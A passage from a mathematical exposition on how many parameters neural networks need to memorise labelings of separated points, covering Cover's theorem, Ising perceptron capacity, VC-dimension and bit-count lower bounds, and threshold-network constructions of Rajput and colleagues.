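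General position now has to hold for the feature vectors, and it can fail even if the original points are in general position. On the unit circle, x1² + x2² equals 1, so the six features of points on the circle span only five dimensions. Six such points have C(6, 5) = 62 realisable labelings, whereas six points that do not lie on a common conic have all 64. The two missing labelings alternate around the circle, which would require the boundary to cross the circle six times, but a conic can cross it at most four times.

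### Separated points can still be degenerate

Cover's count does not depend on distances, so it can still fail for well-separated points that are not in general position. For example, five points at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1 on a diameter of the unit ball in 100 dimensions are delta-separated for delta = 1/2, but a neuron with a bias realises only 10 of their 32 labelings. It would realise all 32 if the five points did not all lie in one three-dimensional flat. However many dimensions and weights it has, a neuron cannot realise every labeling of three points on a line, even when they are delta-separated for delta as large as 1.

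A tiny displacement, on the other hand, greatly changes the count. If n points lie on a line in the plane and each moves by less than a billionth, so that no three remain in line, delta hardly changes, but the number of realisable labelings rises from 2n to C(n, 3) = n² − n + 2. As with the tiny square, the new labelings require precision, since some of them need a boundary that is almost parallel to the line.

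Separation guarantees that one neuron can realise all labelings once delta exceeds √2. Two points x and y in the unit ball satisfy |x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, and |x|² + |y|² is at most 2, so x·y must be negative if the points are more than √2 apart. Suppose that no hyperplane separated the points labeled 1 from those labeled 0. Then some weighted average of the first group would equal a weighted average of the second, at a point u. The squared length of u would be the dot product of the two averages, which is a sum of negative terms, but a squared length cannot be negative. The result applies to at most d + 1 points, because a neuron with a bias cannot realise all labelings of a larger set. At delta = √2 exactly, the guarantee fails because the four corners of a square fit in the unit disc, and one neuron cannot realise XOR on them.

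### Counting for arbitrary points

Häberle and Bölcskei extended the theorem to data that are not in general position. Their bounds depend on the rank r, which is the dimension of the space spanned by the feature vectors, and the Kruskal rank s, which is the largest number such that every s of the vectors are linearly independent. If s = r, the count is exactly C(n, s), as for the points on a line or on the circle. If 1 ≤ s < r, the count lies strictly between C(n, s) and C(n, r).

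Adding the centre O to the corners of the square gives an example of the second case. With the bias coordinate included, the five vectors have rank 3 but Kruskal rank 2, because A, O and C lie on one line. The count is therefore between C(5, 2) = 10 and C(5, 3) = 22. The tilting argument works for any set of points, so it also gives the exact value. The corners alone have 14 realisable labelings. Lines through O realise four of these, since each line must separate A from C and B from D. The five points therefore have 14 + 4 = 18 realisable labelings.

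Häberle and Bölcskei base their proofs on an older formula by Winder, which gives the exact count for any nonzero vectors. It starts from 2^n and subtracts two for every subset whose size exceeds its rank by an odd number. In the example, these subsets are the two triples on a diagonal (rank 2) and the five sets of four points (rank 3). There are seven of them, so the count is again 32 − 14 = 18. The formula is unwieldy for large n because it runs over all 2^n subsets, whereas the bounds use only the two ranks.

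Häberle and Bölcskei also define a capacity for data from a given set E, such as a surface or a collection of subspaces. It is the largest n for which the neuron can realise at least half of all labelings for almost every choice of n points from E. They prove that this capacity is twice the smallest dimension spanned by the features of any part of E with positive size (length for a curve, area for a surface and so on). The part with the smallest span determines the capacity because all n points may fall into it.

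For vectors with 10,000 coordinates of which at most ten are nonzero, a neuron without a bias has a capacity of 20, and the capacity would be the same with a million coordinates. But low-dimensional data do not always give a low capacity. A circle is one-dimensional, yet each of its arcs spans all three dimensions once a coordinate is added for the bias. The capacity on the circle is therefore 6, as for the whole plane, and with the six quadratic features it is 10 instead of 12. A neuron can realise fewer labelings when parts of the data are flat, in the original space or in the feature space.

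### Weights of +1 and −1

Counting bits does limit the neuron if each of its d weights can only be +1 or −1. The weights then have 2^d settings, or d bits in total, so the neuron can realise all labelings of at most d points. An averaging argument gives the same limit for random labels. If n points have normally distributed coordinates and are labeled by coin tosses, a given weight vector (without a bias) labels each point correctly with probability 1/2 and all n points with probability 2^(−n). On average, 2^(d−n) weight vectors fit. The probability that some weight vector fits is at most this average, so it tends to zero as d grows if n exceeds d by a fixed percentage. The capacity is therefore at most one random labeled point per weight. *Discrete perceptrons* (2013) contains a more general form of this "first-moment" argument, in which the weighted sums must clear a margin.

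The true capacity is about 0.833 points per weight, so a neuron with 1,000 two-valued weights can fit about 833 random labels, compared with about 2,000 for real weights. Krauth and Mézard predicted the 0.833 figure in 1989 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. According to *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019), an earlier replica calculation by Gardner and Derrida contradicted the first-moment bound.

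Mathematicians needed more than three decades to prove the prediction. In 1998, Kim and Roche lowered the upper bound from 1 to 0.9963. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gives a complete proof of an upper bound of 0.847, following an argument outlined by Krauth and Mézard. In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, Ding and Sun (2018) proved that below the predicted value a fitting weight vector exists with a probability that stays above zero. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) and a later extension by Nakajima and Sun raised this to near certainty by showing that the transition is sharp. Huang (2024) proved the matching upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*.

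The proofs by Ding and Sun and by Huang each assumed a condition on an explicit function, and only ordinary numerical evidence supported these conditions. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. Huang's condition was harder to verify because it concerns a function on the infinite plane. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region, which a computer could check piece by piece. This completes the proof and places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The result also holds for points whose coordinates are random signs.

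### Why the bit bound is not reached

Consider n = 0.9·d points, which is above the true capacity but below the bit bound. There are 2^d weight vectors and only 2^(0.9·d) labelings, so each labeling is realised by 2^(0.1·d) weight vectors on average. Yet almost every labeling is realised by none, because the weight vectors are concentrated on a vanishing fraction of the labelings. The first-moment argument can't detect this because it uses only the average, which Huang explains is dominated by rare events.

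The cause of the crowding is easier to see if we multiply every point labeled 0 by −1. A weight vector then fits the data if its product with each of these signed points is positive. When the labels are random, the signed points have no preferred direction. When a weight vector has generated the labels, every signed point has a positive component along that vector, averaging √(2/π) ≈ 0.8. For n = 0.9·d, this makes the sum of the signed points about 25% longer than it is for random labels. Other weight vectors that point in a similar direction then have a better chance of fitting all n points. So the labelings that the neuron produces are atypical, and each tends to have a great many weight vectors. The proofs by Ding and Sun and by Huang handle this by fixing an approximation to the average of all fitting weight vectors before counting.

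A symmetric version of the problem supports this explanation. In this version, each weighted sum must lie within a band around zero instead of on one side of zero. If a weight vector w satisfies this, so does −w, so the fitting vectors do not lean in a common direction. The first-moment value is then the exact capacity, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. If the band's width is set so that a random sum falls inside it half the time, that value is one point per weight. The weights carry the same number of bits as before, but there is no 17% shortfall.

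Fitting n random labels takes n/0.833, or 1.2·n, two-valued weights, each of which is one bit. A thousand labels therefore take 1,200 bits, whereas the random codebook for points on a sphere needed 1,016 bits and could fit every labeling. The extra bits come from the architecture, because with a one-sided threshold too many weight settings produce the same labelings. Closeness between points is not the cause, since random points in high dimensions are almost √2 apart when scaled to the unit sphere.

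Below the capacity, fitting weights exist but may be hard to find. If the weights are real, the fitting vectors form a single convex region, and linear programming can find a point in it efficiently. For two-valued weights, Gong and Li proved that, at every ratio of points to weights for which solutions exist, nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that each differs from every other solution in at least a fixed fraction of the d weights. Flipping even one weight usually breaks a solution, because about √d of the weighted sums are so close to zero that the flip has a substantial chance of reversing the sign of each. Solutions with exponentially many others nearby may exist, but they make up an exponentially small share of the total.

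## From counting labelings to counting parameters

An upper bound on the number of labelings a whole network can produce is enough to show that the network needs many parameters. From here on, P is the number of parameters, not the packing number.

Suppose that a family of models memorises every delta-separated set of n points, and pick one of these sets. The family produces all 2^n labelings of it, so its growth function G(n) must satisfy

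2^n ≤ G(n).

If G(n) stays small whenever P is small, this inequality puts a lower limit on P. For one threshold neuron with a bias, G(n) is Cover's count. This count equals 2^n only when n ≤ P, so the neuron needs at least n parameters.

The argument does not use the distance between the points. G(n) is the maximum number of labelings over all placements of n points, however far apart they are, so separating the points cannot raise the number of labelings above G(n). For the same reason, the resulting bounds do not grow as delta shrinks, and proving that closer points need more parameters would require a different argument.

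The argument also does not depend much on realising *every* labeling. A family that realises only half of all labelings of some set must satisfy 2^(n−1) ≤ G(n), so the exponent drops by one. If the family realises only one labeling in a million, the exponent drops by about 20. The bounds below therefore apply almost unchanged to networks that fit typical random labels.

### Multiplying over the neurons

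In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) bound the number of labelings a threshold network can produce by counting one neuron at a time. They order the neurons so that each receives only input coordinates and the outputs of earlier neurons. On n fixed points, the first neuron can produce at most as many output patterns as its growth function allows. Each of these patterns fixes the second neuron's inputs at all n points, so the second neuron's growth function limits its patterns in the same way. Repeating this for the remaining neurons shows that the number of labelings of the network is at most the product of the neurons' growth functions.

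The network that memorised the square, for example, has nine parameters and three threshold neurons, two hidden and one output. Each neuron has two inputs and a bias, so it can label n points in at most n² − n + 2 ways, and the network realises at most (n² − n + 2)³ labelings. From n = 30 onwards this is less than 2^n, the number of possible labelings, so the network cannot memorise 30 points, wherever they lie. The output neuron receives only zeros and ones, so it has four possible inputs and at most 14 ways to label them. Replacing its factor by 14 lowers the upper bound on the number of points the network can memorise from 29 to 21.

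In general, a neuron with p parameters realises at most (en/p)^p labelings if n is at least p. The product over k neurons with P parameters in total is largest when the parameters are spread evenly, which gives

G(n) ≤ (ekn/P)^P for n ≥ P.

Baum and Haussler use this to show that the VC dimension is at most 2P · log2(ek). In *Neural Network Learning*, Anthony and Bartlett (1999) credit the result to Cover (1968).

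Every neuron has at least one weight and a bias, so k is at most P/2. For n = 1,000,000 points, the VC bound then requires about 32,400 parameters. Inserting the growth function directly into 2^n ≤ G(n) is less wasteful and gives

P ≥ n / log2(en/2),

or about 49,000 parameters for a million points. Both versions are of order n/log n.

A more careful count cannot remove the logarithm. Anthony and Bartlett cite a theorem by Maass that, for every P above 32, some threshold network with at most P parameters and k neurons has a VC dimension of at least (P/132) · log2(k/16). Such a network realises all labelings of one favourable set of that many points, so the inequality 2^n ≤ G(n) cannot rule it out. Studying particular labelings can give a stronger bound. For networks with one hidden layer, *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* describes labelings that require n/d hidden neurons,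 or about n weights, with no logarithm.

### Neurons that output real numbers

The multiplication breaks down for ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron can produce infinitely many different outputs on the same n points. The way around this is to count regions in the space of parameters, as in the second proof of Cover's theorem. The tool is a bound that Warren proved in 1968 on the signs of polynomials. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use it in a slightly sharper form: M polynomials of degree at most D in P variables, with P ≤ M, have at most

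2 · (2eMD/P)^P

sign patterns.

Warren's bound is easy to check with a single variable. M polynomials of degree D have at most MD roots in total, and these roots cut the line into at most MD + 1 intervals on which no polynomial changes sign. Each interval and each root gives one sign pattern, so there are at most 2MD + 1 patterns, which is below Warren's bound of 4eMD. With more variables, the roots form curved surfaces, and for D = 1 these are the hyperplanes in weight space used in Cover's theorem.

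To apply the bound, Bartlett and colleagues fix n points and treat the parameters as variables. The network has L layers of neurons, counting the output neuron as a layer, and layer i has k_i neurons.

1. In the first layer, the weighted sum of a neuron at a given point is a polynomial of degree 1 in the parameters. There are n · k_1 such polynomials, and their signs divide the parameter space into regions. Inside one region, each first-layer neuron is either on or off at each point, so its output is either its weighted sum or 0.
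2. The second layer multiplies these outputs by new weights. Inside a region, its weighted sums are polynomials of degree 2, and their signs divide the region further.
3. The same step repeats in every hidden layer, and the degree rises by one each time. If W_i is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i, layer i divides each region into at most 2 · (2e · n · k_i · i/W_i)^(W_i) parts.
4. In each of the final regions, the network's output at every point is a single polynomial of degree L. Warren's bound, applied once more, limits the number of labelings per region.

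Multiplying these numbers gives

G(n) ≤ product over i = 1, …, L of 2 · (2e · n · k_i · i/W_i)^(W_i),

provided that n is at least the sum of the W_i. That sum is at most LP, so the VC dimension is at most of order LP · log P. A parameter in the first layer enters the polynomials of all later layers and counts up to L times, whereas a parameter of the output neuron counts once. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that parameters near the input have a larger effect on the VC dimension. In a threshold network, the outputs of a layer are constant within each region, so the next step involves only that layer's own parameters. The exponents then add up to P, and depth drops out.

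The lower bound is much smaller for deeper networks. Bartlett and colleagues also state their bound with explicit constants, and for a million points it requires about 24,500 parameters for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, 4,500 with ten and 450 with a hundred. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) point out in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that, in general, the requirement is of order n/(L · log n).

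An older bound, by Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), holds for all depths and depends on the number of computation steps instead of layers. In Anthony and Bartlett's version, if a program computes the label from the point and P parameters in at most t steps, each an arithmetic operation, a comparison or the final output, then the VC dimension is at most 4P(t + 2). In t steps, the program can build polynomials of degree at most 2^t and can branch into fewer than 2^t different comparisons. Warren's bound has P as its exponent, so its logarithm is P times a term that grows with the logarithms of the degree and of the number of polynomials. In base 2, both of these logarithms are at most t.

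A ReLU network takes one multiplication and one addition per weight and one comparison per neuron, so t is at most 2P. Hence

n ≤ 8P(P + 1),

and P must be at least of order √n. For a million points, that is 354 parameters. Bartlett and colleagues refine the bound to order PU for a network with U neurons and show that this is the correct order for some ReLU networks.

### How one weight can hold many labels

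A ReLU network with fewer parameters than points must store more than one label per parameter on average. Bartlett and colleagues construct networks that do this to show that their upper bounds are nearly optimal. These networks store m labels as the binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects a weight, and the later layers read out the right digit. Such networks reach a VC dimension of order PL · log(P/L).

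Depth limits how many digits a network can read. Each layer can only multiply the number of linear pieces in the network's function. Reading the last digit of every whole number below 2^m requires a function that switches between 0 and 1 about 2^m times. Bartlett and colleagues prove that m is therefore at most of order L · log(P/L). Multiplying this number of digits by the number of weights, P, gives the VC dimension of their examples.

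Up to constant factors, each bound so far limits n to P times the number of useful digits per parameter. A threshold network can use at most log2(en/2) digits per parameter, or about 20 for the million points. For a ReLU network of unlimited depth, the bound allows 8(P + 1) digits per parameter, or nearly 3,000 at the minimum size. The number of parameters is a meaningful measure of size only because the architecture limits how many useful digits each parameter has.

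### One parameter with infinite VC dimension

The standard counterexample has one real parameter a. It labels a number x with 1 if sin(ax) is at least zero and with 0 otherwise. Anthony and Bartlett prove that, for every n, varying a produces all labelings of the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1).

To produce a labeling, we swap its 0s and 1s, use the result as the binary digits of a number c between 0 and 1, add a final digit 1 so that no sine is zero, and set a = 2πc. For the labels 1, 0, 0, 1 of the points 1, 2, 4 and 8, the swapped digits are 0110, so c is 0.01101 in binary, or 13/32, and a is 13π/16. The four angles ax are 0.8125π, 1.625π, 3.25π and 6.5π, and their sines are positive, negative, negative and positive. Doubling x shifts the binary digits of cx one place to the left. Whole turns don't change the sine, so its sign depends only on the first digit after the point, with 0 giving a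 positive sine and 1 a negative one.

So G(n) = 2^n for every n, the VC dimension is infinite, and counting labelings gives no lower bound on the number of parameters. One parameter can also realise every labeling of almost every other set of n points on a line. By a theorem of Kronecker, if k1·x1 + … + kn·xn = 0 has no whole-number solution except k1 = … = kn = 0, then some a brings the angles a·x1, …, a·xn arbitrarily close to any desired combination, up to whole turns. Almost all choices of x1, …, xn satisfy this condition.

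It cannot do so for every separated set, however. For example, the family cannot label the evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 0, 1, 0. With b = −a, the first two labels require sin b and sin 2b to be positive, so b lies between 0 and π/2, up to whole turns. The third label requires sin 3b to be at most zero, so b is at least π/3. Then 4b lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth label is 1. A family with infinite VC dimension can therefore fail to produce some labeling of four well-separated points.

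The random codebook described earlier gives a different one-parameter family, which does memorise all delta-separated sets. The codebook has a finite number of rows, and the row number is the single parameter. One parameter is therefore always enough if there are no restrictions on how a model uses its parameters.

Anthony and Bartlett show that a network with two hidden neurons can still have infinite VC dimension when its neurons are smooth and look ordinary. They take the standard sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and add a small ripple, c · x³ · e^(−x²) · sin x, where c is now a small positive constant. The sum still rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and on a graph with c = 0.05 it almost coincides with the sigmoid. If the two neurons receive ax and −ax, their sigmoids add up to exactly 1. Subtracting 1 leaves only the ripples, whose sum has the sign of sin(ax) for positive ax.

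This works only with exact arithmetic. To label the tenth point, x = 512, with a = 3, the network must compute the sign of a number with about a million zeros right after the decimal point. If straight line segments replace the curve, even if they approximate it very closely, Warren's bound applies again, so the VC dimension is finite.

For the standard sigmoid itself, Anthony and Bartlett give an upper bound of

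(Pk)² + 11Pk · log2(18Pk²)

for P parameters and k neurons. As k may grow in proportion to P, this allows a VC dimension of order P⁴, and the resulting lower bound on P is only of order n^(1/4), or 44 parameters for a million points. The largest VC dimension they cite for such networks is of order P², so the bound may be far too low.

### Parameters times bits per parameter

Counting digits repairs the argument for every architecture, including the sine. If each of P parameters takes B bits and the architecture is fixed, the parameters hold PB bits in total, so the minimum of n bits for any model becomes

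P · B ≥ n.

The sine family nearly attains this bound. Its one parameter is computed from a number c with n + 1 binary digits.

Vardi and colleagues prove a version in which the connections may also vary with the labels. Identifying the two neurons that a connection joins takes 2 · log2 U bits for U neurons, so the limit on n becomes a constant times PB + P · log P. A network with n^(1−ε) parameters, for ε up to 1/2, therefore needs weights of order n^ε bits. When ε = 1/2, the network has √n parameters and each weight needs about √n bits. For a million points, the 354 parameters allowed by the depth-independent ReLU bound would need to average 2,825 bits each.

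At the usual precisions, the bit bound is often stronger than the bound from VC dimension. For a million points, it requires 31,250 parameters of 32 bits, or 62,500 of 16 bits. Both figures far exceed the VC bounds for deep ReLU networks. For threshold networks, the VC bound is 49,000 parameters, which is stronger than the bit bound at 32 bits per parameter but weaker at 16. The two bounds are equal at about 20 bits per parameter.

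### All sets in general position

The bounds so far hold even for a family that succeeds on only one set of n points. Sontag's bound of (n − 1)/2 parameters, or 500,000 for a million points, is much larger because it applies to families that must succeed on every set in general position. Certain classes of analytic functions (smooth functions that a power series describes near each point) with P parameters fail on an open region of sets of 2P + 2 points. This region contains sets in general position, because an arbitrarily small shift can bring any points into general position.

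Sontag's theorem must be restricted to certain classes of functions. Although the sine is analytic, it can realise every labeling of almost every set of points on a line with one parameter, so no open region of failures exists. The theorem covers the usual networks. Vardi and colleagues cite it as a bound of order n for threshold, sigmoid and ReLU networks, and Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, cites the form (n − 1)/2 for piecewise polynomial activations, which include ReLU.

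Siegel also explains why the theorem does not carry over to separated data. The theorem implies that a network with fewer than (n − 1)/2 parameters cannot succeed on every set in a dense collection, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every possible set of n points. Sets in general position form a dense collection, but delta-separated sets do not for any positive delta, because none of them comes close to a set in which two points are only delta/2 apart. A small network could therefore succeed on all delta-separated sets and fail only on sets with points closer together than delta.

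For ReLU networks, this leaves a range from order √n to order n parameters. Vardi and colleagues construct networks with parameter counts near the lower end for moderately separated points. In that case, memorising every set takes hardly more parameters than memorising one.

### Labels that are real numbers

A linear bound holds again for separated points if the labels can be arbitrary real numbers. On n fixed points, a ReLU network with P parameters defines a map from P-dimensional parameter space to the n-dimensional space of outputs, made up of finitely many polynomial pieces. If P is less than n, the image of each piece has volume zero in n dimensions, just as a smooth curve has no area. Finitely many such images cannot fill the space, so the network cannot produce some combination of labels. Fitting every combination therefore requires P to be at least n, however far apart the points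 are. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* attributes a bound of this order to earlier work.

Siegel notes that an infinite set of allowed labels, such as the whole numbers, is already enough for a linear bound. Warren's bound shows why. Choose T of the allowed labels and put a threshold between each neighbouring pair. The T^n ways to label the points differ in which thresholds the outputs exceed, so the network must produce at least T^n sign patterns of the differences between outputs and thresholds. The regions created by the hidden layers depend on the points but not on T. In each region, the differences are n(T − 1) polynomials in the parameters, which have at most a constant times T^P sign patterns. Therefore

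T^n ≤ constant · T^P

for every large T, which is possible only if P ≥ n.

This bound has the right order, since a number of parameters proportional to n also suffices. Siegel shows this by choosing a direction along which all n points have different coordinates and drawing a piecewise linear function of that coordinate through the labels.

With a finite number of classes, the bound rises more gradually. Vardi and colleagues show that if the number of classes grows like a fixed power of n, ReLU networks need at least order √(n · log n) parameters, because each label contains order log n bits. With finite precision, P parameters of B bits each can memorise n labels of b bits each only if P · B ≥ n · b. If labels and parameters have the same number of bits, the network again needs at least n parameters.

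### Lower bounds by model family

The last column of the table gives the smallest number of parameters that each bound allows for a million points. The bounds in the first eight rows already apply to a single set of points, so they hold for every separation delta at which n points fit in the ball.

| Model family and task | Lower bound on P | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed architecture, B bits per parameter | n/B | 31,250 (B = 32) |
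| One threshold neuron | n | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold network | n/log2(en/2) | 49,000 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | order n/log n | 24,500 |
| ReLU network, L layers | order n/(L · log n) | 4,500 (L = 10) |
| ReLU network, any depth | order √n | 354 |
| Sigmoid network, any depth | order n^(1/4) | 44 |
| Sign of sin(ax) | none from counting | 1 |
| ReLU network, all sets in general position | (n − 1)/2 | 500,000 |
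| ReLU network, infinitely many possible labels | n | 1,000,000 |

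## Threshold networks: weights, neurons and the distance between points

Whatever delta is, a threshold network needs at least about n/log n weights, or 49,000 for a million points. However, the number of neurons needed in the first hidden layer can grow as delta shrinks. Each of these neurons outputs only 0 or 1, depending on which side of a hyperplane a point falls, so later layers can treat two points differently only if at least one of these hyperplanes separates them.

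### One hidden layer

Huang and Huang (1991), in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that n − 1 hidden threshold neurons are enough for any n distinct points. They use a hyperplane to separate the point farthest from the origin from all the others, which is always possible, then remove that point and repeat until one is left. Each hyperplane defines a hidden neuron, so the j-th neuron outputs 1 at the j-th point and 0 at all later ones. The output neuron's bias sets the label of the last point, the output weight of the last hidden neuron sets the label of the point before it, and so on back to the first. The method also works for real-valued labels if the output neuron returns its weighted sum. But every hidden neuron has d weights, so a million points in ten dimensions take about ten million weights.

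For points in general position, Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* reduces the hidden layer to n/d neurons, rounded up. A slightly simpler version shows the idea. The less common label occurs on at most n/2 points, which we can divide into groups of d. A hyperplane through the d points of a group misses all the other points, so two parallel neurons can enclose the group in a slab thin enough to contain no others. The output neuron fires if the input lies in one of the slabs. With two neurons per group, this takes about n/d neurons and n weights in total. For a million points in ten dimensions, that is 100,000 neurons and a million weights, a tenth of both previous figures. The slabs have to be thinner when the points are closer together.

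### Nearly orthogonal outputs

Baum suggested that two hidden layers of about √n neurons might be enough. The difficulty is turning arbitrary separated points into inputs that such layers can use.

Vershynin does this for points on the unit sphere, using two layers of random neurons to make the outputs at different points nearly orthogonal. A later neuron can then store many labels at once. Its weight vector is the sum of the output vectors of all points labeled 1, each with a random sign. Because the contributions of the other points nearly cancel, the weighted sum is close to 1 or −1 at a point labeled 1 and close to 0 at a point labeled 0, and two thresholds separate these cases.

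The first layer must be very wide when delta is small. Each of its neurons has normally distributed weights and fires only if its weighted sum exceeds a high threshold b. If a neuron fires at one of two points delta apart, it also fires at the other with probability at most 2 · e^(−b²·delta²/8). To make this probability small, b has to be several times 1/delta. But a neuron with such a high threshold fires at any given point with probability about e^(−b²/2), so the layer needs a number of neurons exponential in 1/delta² for each point to have some that fire at it. For delta = 0.1, e^(1/delta²) is about 2.7 · 10^43.

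In return, Vershynin's theorem covers networks of almost any shape. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of points it guarantees a network can memorise depends only on the number of connections after the first two hidden layers. Depth and moderately narrow layers make no difference. He remarks that the separation condition does not look tight.

### A different code for each point

Rajput and colleagues removed the exponential by requiring less of the first layer, which only has to give each data point a different code. A point's code is the string of bits that the layer outputs for it. The example below has a million points and delta = 0.1.

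The first layer again consists of random neurons, but without high thresholds. For points on the unit sphere, draw a random hyperplane through the origin. It cuts the plane spanned by two of the points in a line of random direction, which passes between them with probability t/π if they are at angle t. With m such hyperplanes, the probability that some pair remains unseparated is at most

(n choose 2) · (1 − delta/π)^m.

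There are about 5 · 10^11 pairs, and this bound falls below 1 at m = 833. Some set of 833 hyperplanes therefore gives every point its own code. (Rajput and colleagues use the probability delta/(2π), which counts only one of the two ways round that a hyperplane can separate the points. This would give about 1,700.)

If the points lie anywhere in the ball, the neurons also need random biases. If we treat the bias as an extra coordinate, two points at distance delta form an angle of at least delta/2 at the new origin. The same calculation then gives 1,680 neurons.

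### Shorter codes, groups and storage

Codes of 833 bits are much longer than necessary, since 20 bits are enough to number a million points. The next layers shorten them with the exclusive or. Each new bit records whether a random subset of the 833 positions contains an odd number of ones. If two codes differ, their new bits differ with probability 1/2. With 39 new bits, the expected number of pairs of codes that agree on all of them is below 1, so some choice of 39 subsets keeps all codes distinct. As in the network for four points, three threshold neurons compute the exclusive or of two bits, and a tree of such units computes it for a whole subset. The 39 trees together need at most about 97,000 neurons in about 20 layers.

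Next, the construction divides the points into groups of at most √n = 1,000 whose codes begin with the same bits, called a prefix. If more than 1,000 points share a prefix, the construction extends it by one bit, which splits the group in two. At any given length, fewer than 1,000 prefixes can be shared by more than 1,000 points, so the number of groups is at most of order √n · log n. If the codes are evenly spread, the 1,024 prefixes of ten bits are enough. One neuron per prefix detects whether the input belongs to that group.

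The network then has a block of 40 neurons for each group. At a data point, the block for its own group contains a marker bit equal to 1 followed by the 39-bit code, and all other blocks contain zeros. Because the blocks do not overlap, one neuron in the next layer can store the label of one point from every group. Each group has at most 1,000 points, so 1,000 such neurons are enough. The final neuron outputs 1 if any of them does.

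For example, to store label 1 for the three-bit code 101, a storage neuron gives the code bits the weights 1, −1 and 1 and the marker the weight −2. At 101 the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the neuron outputs 1. At any other code the sum is at most −1, such as 1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −1 at 111, so the output is 0. To store label 0 instead, the neuron gives the marker the weight −3, so it outputs 0 at 101 too.

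So each label affects exactly one weight in the network, by setting it to one of two neighbouring integers. Everything else depends only on the points. In the example with 1,024 groups, the storage neurons have about 41 million weights. One million of these contain the labels, and the other 40 million make the neurons respond to the right codes.

### Why the first layer must grow

A general memoriser needs hardly any extra bits when delta is small, because its decoder can round coordinates as finely as necessary. But in a threshold network, at least one first-layer hyperplane must separate each pair of points with different labels. A random hyperplane separates two neighbours at distance 0.1 with a probability of only about 3%, which is why the first layer is so wide.

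Better hyperplanes could reduce this width, but only to a limited extent. Rajput and colleagues prove a lower bound with points in clusters. They scatter √n cluster centres over a sphere and place √n points at distance √delta around each one, half of them labeled 1 and half 0. In high dimensions, most points of a cluster lie within about √(delta/d) of its centre in any given direction. A hyperplane that separates a substantial share of the cluster must therefore pass that close to its centre. The centres themselves typically lie about 1/√d from a hyperplane through the middle of the sphere, so any one hyperplane comes close enough to only about a fraction √delta of them. Since every cluster needs at least one such hyperplane, the first layer must have at least a constant times

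1/(√delta · log(1/delta))

neurons. The result requires n to be at least of order d²/delta, up to logarithms, and at most (C/delta)^(d/2) for a constant C.

### Alternating labels on a circle

A simpler arrangement gives a stronger bound. Place an even number of points at equal distances around a great circle of the unit sphere, and label them alternately 0 and 1. For delta = 0.1, the circle has room for 62 points, which form 62 neighbouring pairs with opposite labels. Some first-layer hyperplane has to separate each pair. A hyperplane that does not contain the whole circle cuts it at most twice, so it separates at most two of the pairs, and the first layer needs at least 31 neurons. For small delta, the bound is about

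π/delta.

At delta = 0.0001 it requires 31,415 neurons, while the cluster formula gives about 11 times an unspecified constant. The rest of the dataset can lie anywhere else in the ball, and in six or more dimensions the volume bound guarantees enough room for a million points.

On the sphere, the random first layer has about (π/delta) · ln(n choose 2) neurons. This is ln(n choose 2) times the width required on the circle, a factor of about 27 for a million points. The dependence on 1/delta is correct, and the two bounds differ only by this logarithmic factor.

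Huang and Huang use the same argument on a straight line, which a hyperplane cuts only once, to show that some sets require n − 1 hidden neurons. A diameter of the ball fits 21 points spaced 0.1 apart, which gives a bound of 20 neurons. A longer curve on the sphere fits more points but cannot improve on the circle, because the number of times a hyperplane can cut it grows at least in proportion to its length. By Crofton's formula, a random hyperplane through the centre meets a curve of length L on the unit sphere L/π times on average, so some hyperplane must meet it at least that often.

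A network still needs many neurons if it is allowed some errors. With a few dozen errors allowed in a million points, it could ignore one circle of 62, but the whole dataset can consist of such circles, because two random great circles in high dimensions are almost perpendicular and rarely come close. With h first-layer neurons, the hyperplanes cut each circle into at most 2h arcs. If the output is constant on each arc, at least 31 − h of the circle's 62 points are wrong. Repeated codes do not reduce the errors, because arcs with the same code must share an output. An error rate of 10% therefore still requires 25 first-layer neurons.

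### Baum's bound of n/d neurons

*On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* shows that some labelings require n/d hidden neurons, which is 100,000 for a million points in ten dimensions. This is compatible with a first layer of 833 neurons because the distance between points is very different in the two results.

A generalisation of the circle makes this visible. For even d, consider the closed curve

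(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos(dt/2), sin(dt/2)),

scaled to lie on the unit sphere. A hyperplane meets it at most d times, because a sum of sines and cosines up to frequency d/2 has at most d zeros in one turn. Now place an even number n of points at equal steps of t and label them alternately. There are n pairs of neighbours to separate and each hyperplane separates at most d, so the first layer needs at least n/d neurons, whatever the depth of the network. The points are in general position, since no hyperplane contains d + 1 of them.

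When n is much larger than d, neighbours on this curve are between about 1.8 · d/n and 3.2 · d/n apart. For a million points in ten dimensions, that is around 0.00002. n/d is therefore at most about π/delta, so the example is no worse than a circle with the same spacing. Rajput and colleagues also note that the points in Baum's example are only of order 1/n apart, so such a set cannot have a million points at delta = 0.1.

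### Counting weights

The construction of Rajput and colleagues has about d/delta weights in its first layer, up to a logarithmic factor, because each neuron receives all d coordinates. A dataset with alternating labels shows that the factor d is also necessary. For delta = 0.1, the dataset has points at −1, −0.9, …, 0.9 and 1 on every coordinate axis, with the origin shared by all axes. These 20d + 1 points are at least 0.1 apart. A point has label 1 if it is an odd number of steps of 0.1 from the origin, and label 0 otherwise.

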